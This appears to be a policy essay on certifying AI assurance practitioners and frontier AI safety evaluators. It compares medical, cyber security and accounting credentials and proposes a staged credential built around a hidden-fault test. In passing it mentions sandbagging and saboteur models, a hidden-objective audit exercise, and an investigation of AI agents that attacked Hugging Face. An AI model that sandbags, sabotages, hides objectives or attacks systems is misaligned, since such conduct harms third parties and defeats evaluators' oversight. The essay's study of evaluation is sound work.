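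Under process certification, a firm that tests model performance could get a quality mark for its testing method. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes technical standards, already offers algorithm and dataset testing that follows published standards, including one for measuring bias. DSIT worried about delay because certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international cyber security scheme, took six months to a year on average. A certified method is also hard to update, and certification might imply "consensus where it does not exist".

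Accreditation would involve UKAS, the national accreditation service, which approves organisations that test, inspect or certify. DSIT doubted that one set of requirements could cover such varied firms. It thought the most feasible option for now was for a UKAS-accredited certifier to check a firm's management system. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate would show that a firm has orderly procedures, but not whether its staff would notice a sandbagging model.

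DSIT preferred professionalisation for the near term. It argued that firms could show they employ skilled people and that newcomers could trust a government-backed qualification to lead to a job. It also said demand was growing, citing a call for registration from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which now leads the consortium. DSIT thought the market was not mature enough for the other two routes.

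The immaturity of the field is also a problem for certifying people, because examiners need agreed answers. People can learn a new method without being recertified, which is an advantage over certified processes. But this favours certifying people only if the certificate measures judgement and the ability to learn. A certificate that tests this year's methods would go out of date as quickly as a certified process. The roadmap also cites no evidence that certified auditors do better work than uncertified ones.

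DSIT warned that immediately setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard "may be premature", because the market was young and nobody had yet worked out which skills the job requires. It proposed starting with auditing, which it considered relatively mature.

DSIT's view seems to contradict that of the American trade groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent", but both could be right if they are describing different work. Auditors have checked hiring software for bias for some years, partly because New York City requires it, while hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer's safety plan. A certificate in "AI auditing" based on the more established work would be weak evidence that its holder could audit a safety plan.

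### Certificates already on sale

Several organisations already offer credentials or courses in this area. DSIT mentions an AI governance certificate from the IAPP (an association for privacy professionals), certifications for data scientists, and a BCS certificate in building AI ethically. DSIT found it hard to establish their quality, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

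UKAS accreditation would mean that an independent body had checked whether the issuer runs its scheme competently, impartially and consistently. The 2023 marking error in the MRCP(UK) examination showed why such checks are useful. But a well-run examination can still test the wrong things, so accreditation would not establish predictive validity.

Employers seem to find existing training inadequate. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, working for DSIT, found that assurance firms rely on training their own AI auditors because outside courses are expensive and few are useful in practice. The researchers thought the IAPP certificate, and courses in fields such as cyber security and internal audit, might teach some of the relevant skills. They found no clear route into AI auditing for someone starting out.

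As an inexpensive first step, an issuer could give its examination to experienced auditors and to beginners. PERFORMS, the breast-screening test, does distinguish experienced mammogram readers from beginners. If experienced AI auditors scored no better than beginners, employers would have good reason to ignore the certificate. Even if they scored much better, the issuer would still need to do the harder check of whether scores predict the quality of the audits people later carry out.

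### The cyber security precedent

The roadmap's main example of a new profession is cyber security. The UK Cyber Security Council was set up to deal with several problems that AI assurance shares, including the lack of universal professional standards. Its Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment is a common framework for judging anyone in the field. Practitioners can then develop in one of several specialisms, a structure similar to that of UK medicine.

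According to DSIT, the model can help employers recognise good professionals and find people with specialist skills. The Council is a precedent for how to organise a profession, but DSIT offers no evidence that organising one this way improves the work, such as figures on whether the people the Council recognises prevent more attacks or find more weaknesses than others do.

Cyber security resembles frontier AI testing more closely than medicine does, since people in both fields look for faults that an adversary may be hiding, using techniques that change quickly. But a cyber security examiner can set a practical task and usually tell whether the candidate has broken into the system. An examiner of AI evaluators would often first have to decide what counts as a correct finding, because it is often less clear whether an AI agent has done anything harmful.

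### Fifteen interviews

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people about what a profession would need. The interviewees had experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington published the study two months before the roadmap.

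The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance exists to test claims about an AI system's performance and risks, and that practitioners need technical and legal knowledge and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each practitioners need, how to apply it, and who should certify practitioners. Some warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it. Some wanted technical standards to make clear what an assurance provider should cover, while others had found that standards narrow the work.

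Groves and colleagues recommended modular certification "tracks" so that a practitioner could show expertise in one kind of work. Some skills, such as navigating a risk management process, apply almost everywhere, but others depend on the setting. Assessing AI in finance, for example, requires different knowledge from assessing social media.

Fifteen interviews are enough to find out what people disagree about, but they are much weaker evidence of how common each view is. If one practitioner in ten held some view, a random sample of 15 would have a 79% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the 15 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to about 18% of practitioners could plausibly disagree. The finding that nobody has settled who should certify is therefore better supported than the finding that three areas of expertise matter.

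Agreement among experts also can't show that the three areas make someone a better auditor. The panels that help set the pass mark for American internists have the same limitation. Somebody would have to test whether auditors with legal fluency find more faults, even though it sounds like a sensible skill to require.

The term "third-party" has no agreed meaning. Groves and colleagues reserve it for assessors who have no contract with the company they assess, and call assessors with a contract "second-party". But DSIT's roadmap for "third-party" assurance is largely about firms that customers hire. By Groves and colleagues' definition, METR was a second party when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI.

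### The consortium

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, initially for one year. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall. techUK runs an industry advisory group. The consortium also has observers, who are not named in the launch announcement.

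BCS lists five workstreams:

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills AI assurance requires |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements for the information assurance providers need |
| Data standards | Recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries |
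| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

The register may not measure competence at first. BCS says it will likely be a way for practitioners to show that they follow the code of ethics. Conduct matters, and the GMC sanctioned the overseas doctors in the PLAB study more often over their honesty than over anything else. But a customer who sees that an auditor is "registered" will probably assume that someone has tested the auditor's skill.

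techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was still under way in late September. This was not late, because the consortium's first year runs until about June 2027. The separate £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund seems to have been delayed. DSIT had planned to open it to applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

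The fund's programme includes a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national authority on measurement. In September the centre asked assurance firms, developers, regulators and others what they could not yet test reliably, to decide which problems to work on first. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that someone choosing an AI system needs to know a test result, its uncertainty and how far it applies in their own setting. The consortium is thus defining the skills of a profession while NPL is still finding out which of the profession's methods need work. NPL belongs to the consortium, which should help, but a certificate written in 2027 might test candidates on methods that the centre later replaces.

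Some members could gain from the result. BCS awards professional qualifications and wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, ideally as Chartered professionals. BSI sells AI auditing, and UKAS would presumably accredit any certifiers. It makes sense to include them, since few other organisations know how to run such schemes. But they have an interest in a larger scheme, much as American medical boards have an interest in recertification, so someone else should test whether it works.

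At a conference in September, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, compared AI assurance with medicine, arguing that society requires doctors to train for years "because bad medical judgment can ruin lives" (O'Sullivan, 2026). The consortium's first-year list includes no supervised practice or examination, so the planned profession has not yet adopted the parts of medicine that Logan praised. She also cited a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification in AI. People who join a professional body are more likely than most to value credentials, and their support doesn't show that either would work.

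The consortium's place in government became uncertain within weeks of its launch. In July a new prime minister announced that DSIT would be abolished. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced the move of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office but did not mention AI assurance. Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, wrote that BCS was waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit. Because the scheme is voluntary, it could continue after a change of department, but some department would still have to provide the government backing it was promised.

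### How much of this reaches frontier evaluators

Few of the people covered by the plan test frontier models. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). That is about 1% of the 12,500 people in the UK's assurance sector. A skills framework based on the whole sector's work will mostly describe work other than testing frontier models.

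AISI is not among the consortium's named founding members. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) places it alongside NPL in work on innovation and measurement, while BCS leads on professionalisation. The roadmap also separates AISI's work on the security risks of advanced AI from assurance across the whole industry. AISI needs a certificate less than a private customer would, because it hires its own testers and can watch them work. Narayan's October statement relied on AISI's expertise and announced plans for cyber defence and for incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention the consortium or professional qualifications.

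The skills the profession certifies may also differ from those safety evaluators need. The Alan Turing Institute concluded that all AI audit roles require knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular sectors. Testing whether a model is sandbagging mostly requires knowing how to draw out its abilities and read its transcripts. Knowledge of employment law, for example, would not have helped Sam Bowman find Anthropic's saboteur models. Modular tracks would solve this only if the compulsory core were small. With a large core, the scheme could reject excellent testers and certify people who have never tested a frontier model.

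The work on information access could be more useful to frontier evaluators than a certificate. DSIT notes that assurance providers often struggle to get the information they need, which can range from documents alone to full access to a system's inner workings. The hidden-objective exercise suggested that such access can decide whether an audit succeeds. If the consortium stated what access each kind of assessment requires, evaluators could cite an independent document when negotiating with developers, and outsiders could more easily recognise a refusal. Developers would not have to comply, though, and DSIT promised only to "explore levers" for putting such guidelines into practice.

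American law could also give the UK register some influence over who audits frontier developers, even if the register's designers mainly had ordinary business systems in mind. UK registration might help a British firm show the competence that Illinois requires or strengthen its entry on California's register, especially as one workstream is meant to make the UK scheme compatible with other countries' rules.

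Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should rely less on early access to companies' models and help to build up British assurance firms. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Under their proposal, AISI could set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could then certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would go beyond AISI's present remit and need a political decision.

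They propose approving firms, which DSIT thought the market was not ready for. But DSIT's main difficulty was that assurance firms do too many kinds of work to share one set of requirements. Requirements for one demanding kind of work would be easier to write, and AISI's staff already do much of that work. AISI could give each applicant a test with known answers, which would measure the firm's competence more directly than inspecting its management system.

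## Which parts of the medical model fit AI safety evaluators

AI safety evaluators could now adopt medicine's use of supervised practice on small tasks and tests on cases whose answers the organisers know. Long compulsory training and validation against real outcomes would suit them badly, because there are few evaluators, their methods change quickly and nobody counts the faults they miss.

### Doctors and evaluators compared

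| | Specialist doctors | AI safety evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Settled knowledge | Experts agree on most examination answers | No generally accepted criteria for an audit |
| Supervised cases | Often hundreds per trainee | A few full evaluations a year |
| Feedback on errors | Deaths, complications and complaints, though hard to attribute | Missed faults may never come to light |
| Responsibility | A named doctor, working in a team | Mostly the organisation |
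| Speed of change | Renewal every five or ten years | Findings can go out of date in weeks |
| Who pays | Patients, insurers and the state | Often donors, with free use of models from developers |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, acknowledges that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for such audits. Some of what evaluators need to know is settled, though. When the US and Singapore institutes got different mathematics scores from the same model, they found the cause by comparing their code. An examiner could fairly ask candidates to find an error like that, or to work out how uncertain a result is after ten attempts. It would be much harder to mark answers about whether a developer's overall risk is acceptable.

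Trainee evaluators would have few supervised cases if each case were a whole evaluation. An American obstetrics resident needs at least 200 spontaneous deliveries, while METR has listed fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023, or about four a year. But each evaluation contains smaller tasks that come up constantly, such as getting a model to use its tools properly or deciding whether a transcript shows cheating. A senior evaluator could rate a trainee on these one at a time, as surgeons now do with residents. Trainees could also practise on models whose weights anyone can download. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that auditors develop their methods on such models.

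Feedback is harder to provide to AI safety evaluators than to doctors. A surgeon usually learns within days that a patient is bleeding, but an evaluator who wrongly clears a model may never find out, because the fault may not appear, or may appear inside the company and stay confidential. Evaluators can learn from serious incidents if someone investigates them properly. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar incidents. With that access, they could also check whether an earlier evaluation had missed a warning, much as hospitals review unexpected deaths.

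It is also unclear how much any one person contributes to the quality of an evaluation. In the Pennsylvania data that Abulela and colleagues analysed, differences between hospitals accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in patients' likelihood of death as differences between doctors. Nobody has made the same comparison for evaluators and their organisations, but the organisation's share could well be larger than in medicine, because access, computing budgets and most of the software belong to the organisation.

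The clearest difference from medicine is how quickly AI systems change. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

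### A very small workforce

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that METR had 31 people, Apollo Research 19 and the UK AI Security Institute 50, a total of 100 at three of the best-known evaluators. The institute has grown since, but METR had only 35 staff in August 2026. Developers and smaller groups also employ testers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a columnist's rough estimate, but it covers more people than just evaluators.

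METR offers salaries of up to $503,000, but its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the real limit on its size was the supply of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

A small workforce makes examinations expensive per candidate. Suppose an examination costs $1 million a year to write and run, however many people take it. The cost would be $93 each for the 10,743 internists who took ABIM's examination for the first time in 2025, but $10,000 each for 100 evaluators. Experienced evaluators would also have to write the questions and mark the answers, taking time away from evaluating models.

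### When AI agents do much of the work

Nobody seems to publish figures on what share of evaluation work is done by AI agents, but one investigation gives an idea. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. Even if all three had only read transcripts for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report describes as "often-unreliable".

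The investigation used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. At METR's highest advertised salary, the 18 person-days on site would cost about $35,000, less than a tenth as much. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the researchers presumably also worked between visits and used some of the credits for experiments. Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model the researchers used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Such a model might have the same blind spots as the agents it was helping investigate.

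Some conventional auditors are moving in the same direction. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reported that the firm now offers external quality assessments (outside reviews of a company's internal auditors) by a team of mostly AI agents. The fact that the firm sells these assessments is not evidence that the agents do them well.

If agents read most of the transcripts, a certificate in reading transcripts covers only a small part of the evaluation. Certifying that someone can supervise agents would be more useful. A good supervisor gives agents the right questions, notices when they have fixed on a wrong idea, and checks some of their work by hand. Suppose 5% of the transcripts that the agents marked as harmless actually contain something serious. A person who reads 59 of them, chosen at random, has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of reading at least one that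 contains a serious problem, though they must still recognise it. An examiner can test whether candidates know how many transcripts to read and choose them at random.

Candidates should therefore take a practical test with the agents they normally use, and the examiner should score the combined result. The certificate would need to name the agent, because a person who does well with one may do worse with its successor. Rerunning an agent on old cases takes little effort, so an examiner could do it after every update and retest the person only if the agent's results had changed substantially. But old cases can leak into training data, so some would have to stay secret.

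### How many cases a validation study needs

Studies that compare two groups, such as the patients of high-scoring and low-scoring doctors, usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. That means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is

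n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The square of the difference is at the bottom, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

In the study by Gray and colleagues, 3.5% of patients died within seven days (interval 3.4% to 3.6%). An 8% reduction would lower that to 3.22%. The table compares this with two studies of AI evaluators, using invented rates.

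| What researchers count | Rates compared | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients who die within a week | 3.5% and 3.22% | About 65,000 |
| Real evaluations that miss a serious fault | 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| Planted faults that evaluators detect | 60% and 80% | 79 |

Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new doctor would. This clustering multiplies the number of cases a study needs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per doctor and ρ is the share of variation that lies between doctors. Abulela and colleagues put that share at 5% on a log-odds scale, which corresponds to only about 0.7% of the variation in who dies when the death rate is 3.5%. With 66 stays per doctor, the multiplier is about 1.46, and each group needs about 95,000 stays. Each quarter of the doctors in Gray's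 study had about 114,000 stays, only about 20% more than needed.

Evaluators could not run the equivalent study. Even if certification halved the rate of missed faults, researchers would need more than 860 real evaluations in total. At METR's rate of about four a year, that would take over 200 years, and ten organisations at that rate would need more than 20. Researchers would also have to find the faults that evaluators missed.

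A study with planted faults is feasible. If each person examined one model, it would need 79 people in each group, or 158 in total, which is more than the three organisations had between them in the 2025 estimate. It makes more sense for each person to examine several models. If differences between people account for 10% of the variation in results, and everyone examines ten faulty models, the number of results needed in each group rises by a factor of 1.9, from 79 to 150, but 15 people can produce them. They would also have to examine some sound models, to measure false alarms.

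Such a study could show that certified evaluators find more planted faults than uncertified ones, but not that they do better in real evaluations, where nobody knows the right answer. The closest substitute is to have experts grade real evaluations without knowing who did them, as surgeons in Michigan graded their colleagues' videos. A study of 29 evaluators would probably detect a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and these grades. Detecting a correlation of 0.18, as between the breast-screening test and cancer detection in real screening, would take about 240 evaluators.

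Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. Agreement does not prove that either auditor is right, because both can make the same mistake. But if they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at least one must be wrong, and researchers can learn this without waiting for an accident. For the foreseeable future, evaluators can validate a credential against planted faults, blind grading and repeated audits, but not against real-world harm.

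### Certifying individuals

The best reason to certify individual evaluators is that their skill goes with them when they change jobs, and a personal certificate would too. It would also help capable newcomers who have never worked at METR or Apollo Research. Evaluators might be more willing to refuse when an employer wants a softer report if they could lose their credential for complying.

Brundage and colleagues propose certification in tiers. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements might cover areas such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without certification could still fill limited roles, such as technical analysis. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

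Separate endorsements make sense because the skills differ. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts, such as whether a model can break into a network, from analysing what all the available facts imply about risk. He sees little reason for one organisation to do both, and thinks it strange that *Frontier AI Auditing* treats them together.

### Accrediting organisations

One reason to accredit organisations is that evaluators need things an individual can't provide: secure computers, enough money to run large tests, procedures that catch a colleague's mistakes, and finances that do not depend on the developer being assessed. An inspector can check all of these, and evidence from hospitals suggests that where people work matters a great deal.

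Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. A lead auditor would take responsibility for each audit, including the work of subcontractors. The inspectors could repeat some audits, and would learn far more that way than by reading an organisation's procedures.

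The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further on independence by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer choose an auditor because it was easy to work with. But the fees would be opt-in, and a developer that disliked its auditors might opt out, unless a law or its customers made that costly.

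Accreditation has not guaranteed good results in medicine, as the wide differences between accredited obstetrics programmes show. The AI proposals also involve a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might be among the first organisations to receive accreditation. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but they should not set the standard alone.

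### Leaving the most sensitive tests to governments

Governments could avoid much of the certification problem by employing the evaluators themselves, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute. A government institute can give its staff classified information about weapons, and its budget does not depend on pleasing developers.

Stein and colleagues compared nine American systems for auditing high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and failures could seriously harm outsiders. In aviation, the government helps design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge security information, and the government only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should be directly involved in safety-critical tests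 of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle most reviews of management and security, as well as tests that only require sending messages to the model.

The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work. Governments may have made the same choice in several industries and been wrong, or they may have been right for reasons that don't apply to AI. Stein and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees. A government would have to recruit them from the same small pool as METR, probably for much lower salaries.

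If lawmakers want a requirement soon, the most practical choice for most audits is to accredit organisations. Government staff would do the tests that involve classified information. An accreditor can check an organisation's security and finances without deciding what every evaluator should know, but it should also test the people who lead audits.

### Would licensing shrink the workforce?

One economic argument for licensing fits AI audits well. Customers often cannot tell a good audit from a bad one, even afterwards, so careless auditors can undercut careful ones on price. A licence sets a minimum standard. Critics, most famously Milton Friedman, reply that professions use licensing to keep out competitors and that it hardly improves quality.

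US states used to require 120 semester hours of college study, about four years, to become a licensed certified public accountant. They raised this to 150 hours at different times, starting with Florida in 1983. Because the dates differed, Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, could compare changes in states that adopted the rule with changes over the same period in states that had not.

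The number of people taking the accountancy examination for the first time fell by 15%. Fewer people failed all four sections in one sitting, but fewer passed all four as well, so the rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios then used online résumés to compare the careers of more than 23,000 accountants. Those who had trained under the new rule were not promoted faster, did not stay longer at their firms and were no less likely to leave public accounting. Their job descriptions were slightly shorter and no more complex than those of other accountants.

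*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the rule requiring a fifth year of study reduced entry by 13% more among minority candidates than among others. The analysis points to differences in family income, which is plausible given the expense of an extra year.

These results are strong evidence about supply but weaker evidence about quality. Promotion is an indirect measure of whether someone audits well, and people choose what to put on a résumé. Barrios found, however, that accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the measure can detect some differences. The study also tested the effect of adding a year of coursework to a licence that already required an examination. Candidates could take almost any courses that year, so the results are little evidence about the effect of requiring them to demonstrate a relevant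 skill.

Suppose a compulsory licence reduced the number of AI evaluators, and therefore the number of evaluations, by 15%. If evaluators had been finding 60% of the faults in each evaluation, those who remained would have to find about 71% to keep the total number found the same (0.60 / 0.85). A good practical test might raise the rate that much by directing people to the training they need, but an extra year of general courses probably would not.

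The objection is therefore convincing against a compulsory licence with many educational requirements. It is much weaker against a voluntary test that anyone can take, especially if people who have not passed can still work under someone who has. Such a test could even increase the supply of evaluators if it helped employers find good people outside the usual organisations. US board certification is also voluntary.

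### What competence cannot secure

A skilled evaluator can still fail for lack of access, as one team probably did in the hidden-objective exercise. Real evaluators face similar limits, and a certificate would not give them more time or money. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some had only days to test a model before release, down from weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with capped use. One company wanted to test models on unpublished software flaws, but information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

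Brundage and colleagues grade audits as well as auditors, using four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. No auditor, however qualified, can yet reach the top two levels. A report that gave the auditor's credentials but not the level of access could make a superficial audit look thorough.

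Independence is a separate problem from competence. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, employed many licensed accountants. A reader commenting on Shlegeris's post argued that the firm kept quiet because Enron was too valuable a client to lose, and that AI evaluators are in a similar position. METR says in its account of its funding that it refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers, but it still relies on the developers for free credits and access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

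In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates METR could cover and could redact non-public information. METR later wrote, with unusual candor, that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected its judgement calls while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The researchers were among the most capable people available, and more training would not have removed the pressure.

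Changing who pays assessors would help more. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an independent fund to pay them, provided they could show a record of testing AI systems and good internal security. Requiring a record would keep out incompetent assessors, but also new ones, unless the fund accepted a test result instead. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that insurers and large customters might insist on audits. They would have reason to demand good ones, since a bad audit could lose them money. That could work for ordinary failures, but probably not for catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover.

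The scope of an audit also matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Better-qualified auditors would have made the audits more accurate, but the law would still have limited what they examined.

### A staged credential

The scheme below is an inference from the evidence on doctors, mammogram readers and accountants. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

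| Stage | What the person does | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Finds errors in evaluation code and transcripts, using any tools | A score, with no required degree |
| Supervised tasks | Completes about 50 small tasks, which senior evaluators rate one at a time | A record of how much supervision they need for each kind of task |
| Hidden-fault test | Judges models, some faulty and some sound, with their usual AI agents | Rates of detection and false alarms, renewed yearly on new cases |
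| Lead evaluator | Signs reports, some of which another team repeats | A status they can lose |

The first three stages would give people scores and records instead of a simple pass, because the studies of complaints and sanctions against doctors found no natural pass mark. Some of the senior evaluators who rate small tasks should come from other organisations, because residency supervisors are reluctant to fail their own trainees. The number of tasks is a guess and should be adjusted after a trial.

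Nobody would need the credential to work as an evaluator, but an accredited organisation would need at least two lead evaluators and would have to report when one left. This would address the risk that an organisation keeps its accreditation after losing its best people. Access and payment would need separate rules. Legislators could accept results from the hidden-fault test as one way, but not the only way, to show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois will require.

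The organisers should pilot the hidden-fault test first, because the rest of the scheme is hard to justify if nobody can measure the skill it is supposed to certify. They could recruit 15 experienced evaluators and 15 technically able beginners, and give everyone the same ten faulty models and ten sound ones. The faults should be of many kinds, including some that arose in ordinary training, so that the result does not depend on one kind of fault.

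The time needed would depend on the difficulty. All 600 judgements would take about 240 hours at the speed of Anthropic's sabotage exercise, but about 19,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, at the speed of the UK sandbagging exercise. Half a day per model would be a reasonable compromise and would take each participant two working weeks. That is a lot to ask of an organisation with 35 staff, but METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute could each lend five people.

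The organisers should decide in advance what result would count as success, and should have no plans to sell the certificate. If experienced evaluators did not clearly beat beginners, the scheme should stop. If they did, experts could grade the participants' real evaluations over the following year without seeing their names or scores. With 30 people, this second step could detect only a strong correlation, about 0.5, between test results and real work. A link as weak as the one in breast screening would probably go unnoticed until many more people had taken the test.
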